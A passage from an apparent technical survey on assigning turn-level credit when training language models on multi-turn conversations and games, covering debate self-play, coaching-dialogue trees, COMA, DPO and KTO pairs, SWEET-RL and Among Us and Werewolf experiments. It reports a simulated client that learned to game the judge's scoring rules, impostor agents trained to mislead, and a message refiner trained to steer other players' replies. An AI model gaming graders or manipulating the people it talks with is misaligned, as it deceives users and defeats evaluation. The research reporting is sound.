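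A third way is to replay only the turns that are likely to matter. *TreeHCA* (2026) does this for language models that solve tasks with tools. It uses turn-to-turn changes in the model's probability of giving the reference answer to decide which turns to revisit and which alternatives to try. It then credits each turn according to the outcomes of its continuations. A game has no reference answer, but a sudden change in the estimated chance of winning could serve the same purpose. The risk is that a mistake is never replayed because it didn't change the estimate.

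### Two speeches at every turn of a debate

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used an early form of replay that needs very little computation. Two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 debated a question about a short story, each defending a different answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater gave an opening speech, then a second after seeing the other's opening.

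For each debate, the researchers picked one debater as the target and made it write two speeches whenever its turn came:

1. The target writes two openings and its opponent writes one, which makes two versions of the first round.
2. In each version, the target writes two second speeches and the opponent writes one.
3. The judge reads the four complete transcripts and gives its confidence in the target's side for each.
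4. A second speech, which appears in one transcript, gets that transcript's confidence as its score. An opening appears in two transcripts and gets the mean of their confidences.

If the first opening leads to confidences of 0.70 and 0.50 and the other leads to 0.60 and 0.30, their average scores are 0.60 and 0.45. The debate produces three preference pairs, one for the openings and one for the second speeches after each opening. It takes nine speeches, compared with four for an ordinary debate. The researchers used 1,252 questions and made each side the target once per question, which produced 7,512 pairs in each of two iterations.

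The scores use both of the ways described above to need fewer playouts. The judge's confidence is a graded outcome, and each pair of second speeches faces the same speech by the opponent. But two continuations per opening are still very few. In the example game, two graded playouts per move would leave a standard error of 0.27 on the gap of 0.16. So the method relies on thousands of noisy pairs being right on average.

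Training also used the size of each difference, which helps when small differences are mostly noise. Two versions trained this way won 71 and 67 per cent of debates against one trained with ordinary DPO, which only takes into account which speech scored higher. Both narrowly lost to the version Arnesen and colleagues adopted, which used the judge's confidence directly.

After training, the model won 82.5 per cent of debates against the version that had only imitated earlier debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The researchers didn't train a model on whole-debate labels for comparison, so we can't tell how much of these gains came from the branching.

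### Trees of coaching conversations

Two methods from 2026 apply the same idea to longer dialogues. Both train a model in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. Another model plays the person seeking help.

*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses balanced trees, in which every candidate gets the same number of continuations. The conversation runs normally for three coach turns. At the fourth, the coach writes three candidate messages and the simulated client writes three replies to each, making nine conversations. Each runs for one more exchange and then branches in the same way at the sixth coach turn, making 81 conversations, which all continue to the eighth coach turn.

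A tree built this way has ten branching points and 469 utterances. GPT-5.4-mini rates each of the coach's 204 messages from 1 to 5 on three skills: encouraging the client's own talk of change, responding well to resistance, and empathy. A message's score on each skill is its own rating plus a discounted average of the scores that follow:

Q(message) = rating + γ × average Q of the continuations

The discount factor is 0.5. If it applies once per coach turn, a rating four turns later counts one sixteenth as much as the message's own rating. The printed formula also discounts at the client's replies, which would make the fraction 1/256. Either way, the message's own rating has more than half the total weight, so the method mainly measures the judge's rating of the message itself, with some allowance for what it leads to.

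A candidate at the fourth turn is judged from 27 complete conversations. These all branch from just three client replies, so they contain much less information than 27 independent playouts would. Each iteration used three trees and produced 50 to 70 preference pairs for the coach. Each pair therefore took 20 to 28 utterances, compared with three speeches in the debates, although the same trees also supplied pairs for training the client.

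The trained coach, based on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, averaged 4.24 over four kinds of simulated client, compared with 3.99 for GPT-5.5 when its prompt included the scoring rules. However, the same judge gave both the training scores and the final scores. A human practitioner agreed with the judge's preference in 62 of 80 pairs (77.5 per cent), but Long and colleagues chose pairs with large score differences, so agreement on typical pairs could be lower.

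*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) branches at every turn but follows each branch for only five messages. The model writes several candidate replies, and each gets one simulated continuation. GPT-3.5 rates the resulting conversations using a questionnaire. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1, and the conversation continues from the best one.

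| | Debate | Health coaching | Preference tree with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per branching turn | 2 | 3 | Not reported |
| Continuations per candidate | 2 for an opening, 1 for a second speech | 27 at the fourth turn, 3 at the sixth | 1 |
| Where a continuation ends | End of the debate | Eighth coach turn | Five messages later |
| Score | Mean judge confidence | Discounted sum of ratings | Rating of the conversation so far |

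Choosing the best and worst of several candidates after one playout each can make equally good candidates look different. Suppose four candidates in the example game all have the same 0.62 chance of winning as S. If each playout is scored only as a win or loss, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one wins and one loses, which produces a preference pair even though neither candidate is better. A graded score reduces this problem, and requiring a minimum difference between the two scores can screen out some of the false pairs.

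Baruch and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for seven iterations with look-ahead and for seven without. The original model scored 3.45. The best model without look-ahead scored 3.78 and the best with it 3.98, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Of the two questionnaires behind the score, only the one about the therapist-patient relationship showed a significant gain from look-ahead. The gap was larger at the last iteration, with scores of 3.57 without look-ahead and 3.98 with it. GPT-3.5 played the patients, rated the branches and gave the final scores, so any bias in its judgements would affect all three.

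### Hidden cards and simulated opponents

Replaying a game of hidden information with the same hidden cards gives the wrong comparison. In the earlier example, folding gave the player a 0.50 chance of winning the match, while calling gave a 0.90 chance against a weak card and 0.30 against a strong one. Replays with the strong card will favour folding, although calling was the better decision given what the player knew.

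The replays therefore have to deal the hidden card again, in proportion to how likely each card was given everything the player knew, including the opponent's behaviour. Suppose the opponent raised before the player's choice, and always raises with a strong card but only half the time with a weak one. The strong card then has a probability of two thirds, and calling is worth 1/3 × 0.90 + 2/3 × 0.30 = 0.50, the same as folding. Dealing weak and strong cards equally often would give calling a value of 0.60, which is 0.10 too high.

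Hidden roles are harder to resample, because a new role has to fit everything the player has already said. If the opponent is a language model, we can calculate how probable its messages would have been under each role. For a human opponent, we need a model of how people talk in each role.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses replay in a game of this kind. Its method, CREDIT, takes hidden states that look the same to a player but call for different decisions, and replays the alternative first steps under each one. It values a request for information as the reward that follows it minus the best reward that follows any alternative. CREDIT uses the results to improve the agents' prompts rather than to train the models.

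Simulated opponents cause errors that extra playouts can't remove. Suppose a simulated opponent fails to punish the rash move, so that R leads to the good position as often as S does. The playouts will then show no difference between the two moves, and running more of them will make this wrong answer look more certain. Lewis and colleagues' negotiator, described earlier, had a similar problem when people walked away from deals that the simulated partner would have accepted.

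In the coaching experiment, the coach's score levelled off at about 3.1 when Long and colleagues trained it against an unchanging client. When they also trained the client, rewarding it for replies that led to worse coaching, the coach reached 4.25. They attribute the plateau to the fixed client becoming too easy, so that all three candidates got similar scores and comparing them taught the coach little. However, the test favoured the second coach because the test client came from that coach's training run.

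The client also learned to exploit the scoring rules. By the eighth iteration, 82.5 per cent of its messages in a test with the original coach were mainly emotional, up from 13.5 per cent at the start. Under the judge's rules, a coach gets low marks for trying to draw out reasons for change when a client is upset, so emotional messages were an easy way to lower the coach's score. Real clients have no incentive to do this, so a coach's reply that works well against this client may not be the best reply to a person.

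### What to put in place of the original move

A comparison also needs a suitable alternative to the move being judged. *Difference rewards*, an older method for teams, compare the team's reward with the reward it would have received if one member had taken a default action. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead describes a comparison with the reward the team would have received without that member. Foerster and colleagues note that a good default is often hard to choose, and that each member needs a separate simulation.

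*The Trace Is the State* (2026) proves that deleting a message, the obvious default in a conversation, can bias the result when other agents read that message. Deletion changes the texts they respond to, and more playouts don't shrink this error. If we delete a promise from a negotiation, for example, the other player's later replies respond to a transcript that normal play might never produce. The paper's method, C3, measures credit by having the agents actually carry out the counterfactual, and the paper gives a condition under which the estimate is unbiased. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, warns that C3 needs more computation as the record gets longer and the number of messages grows.

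Foerster and colleagues avoid choosing a default by averaging over everything the player might have done. Their method is called counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA. If *a* is the player's action, *b* is what its teammates did at the same moment, and *h* is what the player has observed, then

Adv(*s*, *a*, *b*) = Q(*s*, *a*, *b*) − Σ π(*a*′ | *h*) Q(*s*, *a*′, *b*)

The sum is over all the player's possible actions *a*′, with the teammates' actions held fixed. COMA estimates the action values with a neural network that is given the whole game during training, so it needs no extra playouts. The subtracted average doesn't depend on the action the player took, so it is a valid baseline.

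Suppose two teammates each toss a coin to decide whether to attack. They win with probability 0.9 if both attack, 0.3 if only one does and 0.5 if neither does. Their average chance of winning is 0.5. Anna attacks and Ben waits, so their chance is now 0.3. An ordinary advantage is the same for both of them, 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. COMA instead averages over one player's options while keeping the other's choice fixed. With Ben waiting, Anna's two options average 0.4, so she gets −0.1. With Anna attacking, Ben's average 0.6, so he gets −0.3. Ben's penalty is larger because changing his choice would have helped more.

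Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small StarCraft battles, with a separate policy controlling each unit. They compared it with a version that subtracted the ordinary value of the position instead:

| Battle | Wins with COMA | Wins with the ordinary value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87% | 83% |
| 5 marines | 81% | 71% |
| 5 wraiths | 82% | 76% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47% | 39% |

COMA did best in all four battles, but the margins of error overlap in every one except the one with five wraiths. The units also received rewards for damage throughout each battle, so the experiment didn't test learning from the final result alone.

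COMA's formula is hard to apply to conversation for two reasons. First, it averages over all the actions a player could take. A StarCraft unit has a short list of actions, but a player could write too many different messages to evaluate them all, so the average would have to come from a sample. Second, the formula holds the teammates' actions fixed, which makes sense when everyone acts at once. In a conversation, the others reply to what the player wrote, so after changing a message we have to let them reply again.

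## How do scores become turn-level preference pairs?

Replays and value estimates give each turn a score, but DPO learns from pairs of responses. Because of how Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, not every two scored turns make a valid pair.

### Why both responses need the same prompt

Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the score of response *a* in position *s*, which in a game would be its action value. DPO aims for the policy with the highest average score, minus a penalty of β times its divergence from the reference model π₀. The best policy is

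π(*a* | *s*) = π₀(*a* | *s*) × exp(*r*(*s*, *a*) / β) / Z(*s*)

The normalising term Z(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can't calculate it for a language model, because it is a sum over every message the model could write. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*r*(*s*, *a*) = β ℓ(*s*, *a*) + β log Z(*s*), where ℓ(*s*, *a*) = log [π(*a* | *s*) / π₀(*a* | *s*)]

The log-ratio ℓ is positive if the policy is more likely than the reference model to give the response. Two responses to the same prompt have the same Z(*s*), so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. DPO assumes that a judge prefers *a*⁺ to *a*⁻ with probability σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss for one pair is then

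Loss = −log σ(β ℓ(*s*, *a*⁺) − β ℓ(*s*, *a*⁻))

If the responses come from different positions, the normalising terms don't cancel. In the example game, a blunder in the good position and an accurate move in the poor one both have an action value of 0.50. If we pair them and label each as preferred half the time, DPO makes their log-ratios more similar, although the best policy makes the blunder less likely and the accurate move more likely. The loss omits β log Z(good) − β log Z(poor), which here equals the difference between the values of the two positions, 0.40, for any β.

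Suppose we pair second moves from won games, as chosen responses, with second moves from lost games, as rejected ones, without matching the positions. B is the second move in 31.5 per cent of wins and 71.7 per cent of losses. B is therefore the chosen move in about 15 per cent of the pairs whose moves differ, compared with 10 per cent when the positions match. In 11 per cent of all pairs, A is chosen in the good position and rejected in the poor one. Training on any of these pairs lowers the probability of A in the poor position, although A is the better move there.

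Two games that start from the same prompt usually have different prompts from the second turn onwards. If we compare the whole games, a normalising term remains for every position. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with one on changes in how often the policy reaches each position and takes each action there. This leaves a single normalising constant, and adjusting for length makes it cancel between a long game and a short one.

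The loss used by Shi and colleagues gives early turns more weight, the opposite of the discounting described earlier. With a discount factor of 0.8 and five turns, the weights fall from 1.00 for the first turn to 0.12 for the last. They concede that no loss of this kind can be exact for every multi-turn task, and present theirs as a good approximation.

### Leaving out the opponent's words

A game transcript also contains text that the player didn't write. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading its output. They excluded this output from the loss because the model doesn't control it. The output's probability is the same under the trained policy and the reference model, so it cancels from the ratio of the two models' probabilities.

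If we include an opponent's replies as though the player had written them, DPO teaches the model to produce the replies opponents gave in games the player won. In the forty-turn game described earlier, that would include the second player's oversight at turn 34. Self-play makes this worse, because the same model also plays the opponent. In a turn-level pair, the opponent's earlier messages belong in the prompt, and each response has to stop before the opponent's next reply.

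Leaving out the replies doesn't remove their effect on the result. Xiong and colleagues show that a comparison of whole games also omits this sum:

Σ [V(position after the reply) − average V over the possible replies]

This is the luck term from the earlier decomposition, with values that include the penalty for diverging from the reference model. It is zero when the history determines every reply, as with code, but not when a person or another language model replies, and the loss is then biased.

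Suppose a player wins one game by playing R, reaching the good position and playing A, and loses another by playing S, reaching the poor position and playing A. The moves in the won game have advantages of −0.08 and +0.20, a total of +0.12, while those in the lost game total +0.28. A whole-game pair still labels the first game as preferred, and training on it raises the probability of R. Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the missing sum with a value network and correcting the training loss for it, but leave this to future work. Turn-level scores that average over several replies avoid most of the problem.

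### From scored turns to pairs

The conversion has five steps:

1. Take a position from a recorded game and write the prompt from what the player could see at that moment.
2. Sample several actions from the current policy.
3. Score each action by replaying the game or with a value estimate.
4. Pair a higher-scoring action with a lower-scoring one if the gap is at least some margin, and discard the near-ties.
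5. Count the remaining pairs at each turn number, and sample more positions from the turns with too few.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) justifies working on one position at a time by proving that separate improvements in each position add up to an improvement in the whole conversation, provided that the action values reflect how the whole conversation turns out.

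The margin in step 4 is a trade-off between errors and lost data. Suppose we score each move in the example game by its win rate over eight playouts:

| Smallest gap accepted | S–R comparisons kept | Kept S–R pairs reversed | A–B comparisons kept | Kept A–B pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gap | 84% | 22% | 96% | 1.4% |
| 0.25 | 54% | 15% | 85% | 0.3% |
| 0.375 | 30% | 9% | 67% | under 0.1% |
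| 0.5 | 14% | 6% | 44% | under 0.1% |

A margin of 0.375 cuts the share of reversed S–R pairs from 22 to 9 per cent but discards 70 per cent of the comparisons. We could get about the same accuracy by running 27 playouts per move and keeping every pair that isn't tied. That takes about 57 playouts for each pair kept, compared with 53 with the margin, so the margin saves little computation here. The margin also exaggerates the differences, because every S–R pair it keeps has a measured gap of at least 0.375, more than twice the true gap of 0.16.

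The table also shows why step 5 is needed. Every game has one opening and one second move, but with a margin of 0.375 the A–B pairs outnumber the S–R pairs by more than two to one. In a long game, using one margin for all turns could remove most of the pairs from early turns, whose effects are harder to measure.

Reversed pairs do less harm when a position recurs often. If one position supplies many S–R pairs and 22 per cent are reversed, DPO converges to a predicted preference for S of 78 per cent. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that picks S and R equally often, the policy then picks S more than 99.99 per cent of the time. But a position in a long conversation may supply only one pair, and if that pair is reversed, only pairs from similar positions can correct the error.

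DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the opposite order to their label. Its update is proportional to σ(β ℓ(*s*, *a*⁻) − β ℓ(*s*, *a*⁺)). Once β ℓ is 2 higher for S than for R, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.12 and a pair with its label reversed has a weight of 0.88. This weighting helps the policy learn difficult distinctions, but it also gives the remaining labelling errors a lot of influence.

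### Choosing the shortest message that works

Turn-level pairs are much easier to make when the result of a message is known straight away. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated reference games, in which a speaker describes one of four images and a listener guesses which one. They play 20 rounds, so each image comes up five times, and people usually settle on shorter descriptions as they go.

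In each round of simulated play, the speaker model writes four descriptions and the listener model guesses from each. The chosen response is the shortest description that led to a correct guess, and the rejected responses are any that were longer or led to a wrong guess. For example, if descriptions of 7 and 12 words succeed and those of 4 and 9 words fail, the 7-word description is preferred to each of the other three. One of the four attempts, picked at random, becomes part of the history, and the game continues.

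All four descriptions answer the same prompt, so the pairs are valid. Scoring each description takes one guess rather than playing the game to the end. The score is based only on the current round, so a description gets no extra credit for establishing a phrase that both sides can reuse later. The model still learned to reuse phrases, because its prompt contained the earlier rounds and a short description often succeeded once the listener had seen a similar one.

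Vaduguru and colleagues trained the speaker with a close relative of DPO and tested it with human listeners. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 per cent shorter and its success rate rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. When the researchers based pairs on success alone, the speaker was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7 per cent during the game. Pairs based only on length produced short messages that listeners often misunderstood.

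### Marks and weights instead of pairs

KTO needs only one response per position. We can mark a turn desirable if its estimated advantage is above a threshold and undesirable if it is below the negative of that threshold, and leave out the rest. With exact advantages and a threshold of 0.05, this labels every move in the example game correctly. A threshold of 0.10 leaves out S and R. MaKTO, a system for the hidden-role game Werewolf, also trains on single marked turns with KTO.

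*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the formula. Training maximises

- λ_D × σ(β(ℓ − *z*₀)) for a desirable response
- λ_U × σ(β(*z*₀ − ℓ)) for an undesirable one

The weights λ_D and λ_U can compensate for having more of one mark than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues base the reference point *z*₀ on how far the policy has moved from the reference model on average. A response counts for more as its log-ratio moves to the correct side of that point.

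The normalising term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but not when a response is used alone. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that a method for single responses has to learn this term explicitly. A reference point shared by all positions doesn't correct for some positions being better than others, so the marks have to. The threshold should therefore apply to the advantage, not the action value.

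KTO also differs from DPO in how it treats labels that may be wrong. Its update is largest when the log-ratio ℓ is near the reference point *z*₀ and shrinks in both directions. When β(ℓ − *z*₀) is 4 or −4, the update is only 7 per cent of its maximum. A label that strongly contradicts the policy's log-ratio therefore has little effect, whether it is the label or the policy that is wrong.

A third option is to multiply each turn's update by its advantage, Adv(*s*, *a*) × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*). A then gets 2.5 times the weight of S, whereas an ordinary DPO pair doesn't record the size of the gap. This can change what the model learns. In the earlier card game, calling scores 0.40 higher than folding against a weak card and 0.20 lower against a strong one. If the scores depend on the hidden card, calling is the preferred move in half the pairs and folding in the other half, so DPO learns no preference.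 Weighting by the advantage still favours calling, which is better by 0.10 on average.

This formula doesn't limit how far a negative weight can push a probability down, so each update usually needs a further restriction. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a restricted version with weights based on rewards of only +1 and −1. It matched DPO on chat data for every model they tried except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, but it was sensitive to its settings.

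### SWEET-RL

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete system for turning final results into turn-level pairs. It also introduces a benchmark for the system, ColBench, in which a model works with a simulated human.

In the programming task, the model gets a short description of a Python function and can ask the simulated human about missing details. The simulated human sees a reference solution and answers in words, but doesn't write code. After at most ten rounds, the model submits its function, which succeeds only if it passes all ten hidden tests. In the design task, the model writes a web page, and the simulated human describes how it differs from a reference page. The score is the similarity between the two pages. Each task has 10,000 training problems.

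SWEET-RL first trains a critic, the model that scores turns, and then the policy:

1. Take two recorded conversations about the same problem and label the one with the better result chosen.
2. Give the critic the reference solution, which the policy never sees.
3. Train the critic so that its turn scores add up to more for the chosen conversation than for the rejected one.
4. At each turn of the recorded conversations, sample 16 candidate messages from the policy and rank them with the critic.
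5. Pick a message at random from the top half as chosen and one from the bottom half as rejected, and train the policy on the pair with DPO.

In the programming task, the critic's score for a message is the average log-ratio of its tokens, calculated with the reference solution in the prompt. The researchers chose this over an ordinary value estimate because it stays close to predicting text, which a language model already does. Step 5 doesn't require a minimum gap between scores, so two messages near the middle of the ranking can form a pair even if they are almost equally good.

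The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The design win rates below compare each model's pages with those of GPT-4o.

| Method | Programming success | Design win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 40.4% | 50.0% |

SWEET-RL's 6-point lead over whole-conversation DPO in the programming task is nearly three standard errors, if we treat the results on the 1,000 test problems as independent. Its 5.4-point lead in the design task, which has 500 problems, is less than two standard errors. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama as the policy, the lead in programming was 3.8 points. With only 3,000 training conversations, SWEET-RL did worse than whole-conversation DPO, because the critic needs enough data to become reliable.

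Most of the benefit depended on the reference solution. Without it, SWEET-RL's success rate in programming fell to 31.2 per cent, below the 34.4 per cent for DPO on whole conversations, so splitting credit between turns was not enough by itself. Replacing the critic's average log-ratio with a separate numerical output also lowered success, to 36.2 per cent. Adding up the log-ratios instead of averaging them made the policy write shorter and shorter messages, and success fell to 3.6 per cent.

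ColBench is collaborative, and its simulated human answers the model's questions from the reference, so the model can obtain much of the information given to the critic. An opponent in a competitive game has reason to hide or misrepresent such information. A critic given the opponent's cards or role could then produce conflicting pairs, as in the card game above.

### Is turn-level credit already in the model?

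DPO on whole conversations may need no separate turn scores. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that a model trained this way already contains them. For the best policy under DPO's penalty, each step satisfies

β ℓ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + V(*s*ₜ₊₁) − V(*s*ₜ)

If the only reward comes at the end, the log-ratio of every earlier step is proportional to the change in value, the same quantity we used to score turns with a value estimate. When we sum over a whole sequence, the intermediate values cancel and leave the total reward minus V(*s*₀). Two sequences with the same start share V(*s*₀), so it cancels when we compare them. Training on whole sequences can therefore find the credit for each step without step labels.

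The argument requires that both sequences start from the same prompt and run to the end, and that each action fully determines the next position. The last condition holds when a model writes an answer token by token, because the next position is the existing text plus the new token. It fails when an opponent replies unpredictably, the case Xiong and colleagues identify as biased.

Even when the conditions hold, the theory describes the best policy, not the one learned from a limited number of games. The DPO update gives every turn of a won game the same positive weight, just as whole-game labels do. Turns within that game can end up with different credit only because they also appear in other games or resemble turns that do.

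The paper's direct evidence is a demonstration with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The log-ratios changed mainly at the two false statements. Rafailov and colleagues call this an early sign and ask for larger tests.

SWEET-RL's critic uses the same idea, since it learns turn scores from whole conversations through log-ratios. Its results are weak without the reference solution, which suggests that extracting the credit adds little unless the critic has extra information.

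iStar, the method of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, extracts the credit during training and has no hidden solution to help it. In each round, the policy makes several attempts at the same task, and a program or a judge model ranks the results. A second model then trains on pairs of better and worse attempts with a whole-sequence DPO loss that includes only the player's own text. A turn's score is β times the log-ratio between this second model and the previous version of the policy.

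iStar standardises the final results and the turn scores separately and adds them together. If half the attempts succeed, each successful one gets about +1. A turn in it with a standardised score of −1.5 then ends up at −0.5, so training can discourage a bad turn in a successful attempt. The policy's update is weighted by this combined advantage, with no pairs of single turns.

The method needs several complete attempts from the same starting prompt and some way to rank them, but it doesn't need labels for individual turns or replays from the middle of an attempt. In Sotopia, a set of social conversations in which each participant has a private goal, iStar raised goal completion by up to 14 per cent when models talked to copies of themselves and by up to 48 per cent when they talked to GPT-4o, which also scored the conversations. The turn scores can still reflect luck because replies in Sotopia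 are unpredictable. The gains also don't show how accurately iStar credited each message.

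## How can an utterance be credited when it works only through what others believe?

Messages are harder to score than moves. A capture in chess changes the board immediately, but an accusation changes nothing until other players believe it and act on it. The problem is greatest in hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us, where a few players secretly work against the rest, who must identify them by talking and voting.

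The same words can help or hurt depending on roles that the speaker can't see. Suppose either Green or Red is the impostor, and the evidence gives Green a 70 per cent chance of being guilty. A player accuses Green, which raises the probability that listeners assign to Green's guilt by 0.5. This moves them towards the truth in 70 per cent of games and away from it in 30 per cent, for an average shift of 0.20 towards the truth. As with calling against a hidden card, the decision is good on average, but labels from single games would often mark it as bad.

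A team also shares a single result. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a player can vote for the right person and still lose, or vote for the wrong person and win because enough others voted correctly. If three teammates each speak twice before a vote, whole-game labels give all six messages the same mark.

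### Rewarding influence

One solution is to reward influence directly, as Jaques and colleagues did in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their agents sent each other a symbol at every step. Each agent earned the game's own reward plus a bonus for how much its symbol influenced the others. The researchers measured this influence by comparing the others' behaviour with what they would probably have done after a different symbol.

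*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that a reward of this kind counts any effect on other agents, whether or not it benefits the speaker or the listeners. Jaques and colleagues argue that this matters less for messages, because a message should influence a listener only if it contains information that helps the listener earn reward. But this holds only if listeners have learned to ignore useless and misleading messages.

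### Scoring a message by the beliefs it changes

Sarkar and colleagues reward influence only when it moves listeners towards the truth. They use a text version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. The crewmates walk between rooms and complete tasks while the impostor tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, each survivor speaks twice, and then all vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the impostor or finish their tasks, and the impostor wins once only one crewmate is left.

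Before the discussion and after every message, the program asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probability the model gives each answer. These surveys don't affect the game, but they provide two training signals.

The first is the listening loss, which trains a crewmate to identify the impostor:

Listening loss = −log π(*q* | *h*)

Here *q* is a vote for the true impostor and *h* is everything the crewmate has seen and heard. A crewmate that gives the impostor a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives it 0.80 has a loss of 0.22. The program stores the impostor's identity, so nobody has to label the data.

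The second signal is the speaking reward. Let *B* be the sum of the living crewmates' probabilities for the true impostor. A crewmate's message earns the change in this sum:

Speaking reward = *B* after the message − *B* before it

Suppose three crewmates give the impostor probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a message changes these to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The sum rises from 0.9 to 1.3, so the speaker earns 0.4. An accusation that turns the group against an innocent player earns a negative reward, even if the crewmates go on to win. (As printed, the sum includes the speaker's own belief, so a crewmate can also earn reward by becoming more certain itself.)

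This is the same method as scoring a turn by the change in value, except that the total belief replaces the chance of winning. The full training objective combines both signals with the ordinary reward for winning and completing tasks:

Loss = game loss + λ_L × listening loss − λ_S × speaking reward

The weights λ_L and λ_S set the strength of each signal, and the speaking reward also has a discount. Impostors train on the game reward plus the negated speaking reward, so they learn to mislead.

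The speaking reward is useful only if the listeners understand what they hear. The original 1.5-billion-parameter language model identified the impostor with only 20 per cent accuracy. Training on the listening loss alone raised accuracy to 62 per cent.

### How much the speaking reward added

Crewmates trained with both signals won twice as often as those trained on the game reward alone, and more than three times as often as an untrained model over four times their size. Training on the game reward alone improved play but not the ability to find the impostor. Under this training, even a model that had already learned to listen soon lost the skill and voted for every player with equal probability.

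Most of the improvement came from the listening loss, and adding the speaking reward increased the win rate only slightly. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that a model trained to listen also becomes a better speaker, because it already tends to share its suspicions in coherent messages. For stability, the researchers set the weight on the listening loss to 3.0 with the speaking reward and 0.1 without it, so the small gain from adding the speaking reward could come partly from the stronger listening signal.

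In these tests, the impostor and one crewmate were fixed models trained only to listen. Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors and crewmates against each other over several rounds, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 per cent. This suggests the crewmates' way of talking does more than exploit a weak impostor.

### Scoring a message by the likely reply

We can't always survey the other players' beliefs. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, instead score a message by the reply it is likely to get. The name comes from an economic model in which a leader acts first, after predicting how a follower will respond. Here the leader is the current speaker and the follower is the next one. Training works as follows:

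1. A large language model writes a draft message. It also writes three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that it would not.
2. A smaller model, the refiner, rewrites the draft in eight ways.
3. A frozen model with 72 billion parameters stands in for the next player and calculates the probability of each of the six replies after each version.
4. Each version gets a score, and training makes the refiner more likely to write versions that score above the average of the eight.

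The score for a message *u* is

Score(*u*) = Σ log P(desired reply | *u*) − Σ log P(undesired reply | *u*)

This resembles a replay that stops after one turn. Scoring all eight versions takes 48 probability calculations but no playouts. During training, the stand-in receives the next player's hidden role, which makes its predictions more realistic.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested the refiner in Werewolf, Avalon and One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a shorter variant with a single vote. They added it to ReAct, a general prompting method, and to the best existing agent for each game. They ran 500 matches of each game, drawing every player at random from six agents.

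| Game | Agent | Win rate without refiner | Win rate with refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | ReAct | 35.0% | 39.7% |
| Werewolf | Best existing agent | 38.6% | 44.7% |
| Avalon | ReAct | 48.7% | 56.4% |
| Avalon | Best existing agent | 57.4% | 61.3% |
| One Night Ultimate Werewolf | ReAct | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| One Night Ultimate Werewolf | Best existing agent | 48.5% | 51.5% |

All six differences are positive, but if we treat each player's result as independent, only the best agent's gain in Werewolf and ReAct's gain in Avalon exceed two standard errors. The real uncertainty is larger because teammates win and lose together. Gains were bigger when a whole team used the refiner against a team of plain ReAct players. The villagers' win rate in Werewolf rose from 18 to 52 per cent in these matches, although each figure comes from only 50 matches.

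In the same test, a refiner trained only to avoid undesired replies won 18 per cent of its games as the villagers, no more than plain ReAct. One trained only to draw desired replies from the next player won 46 per cent. One reason may be that the score is logarithmic, so making an undesired reply ten times less likely earns the same reward even if the next player would never have given that reply.

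The refiner learned to steer the conversation. Over three passes through the training data, the similarity between the next player's actual reply and the desired replies rose from 0.53 to 0.73. The training also made messages longer. Zhang, Ye and colleagues call influence on the next player a first-order approximation of influence on the result, because that player's words affect the following speaker, and so on until the vote. The approximation is poor if the next speaker already agrees and the undecided voter speaks later.

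### Asking a language model which messages mattered

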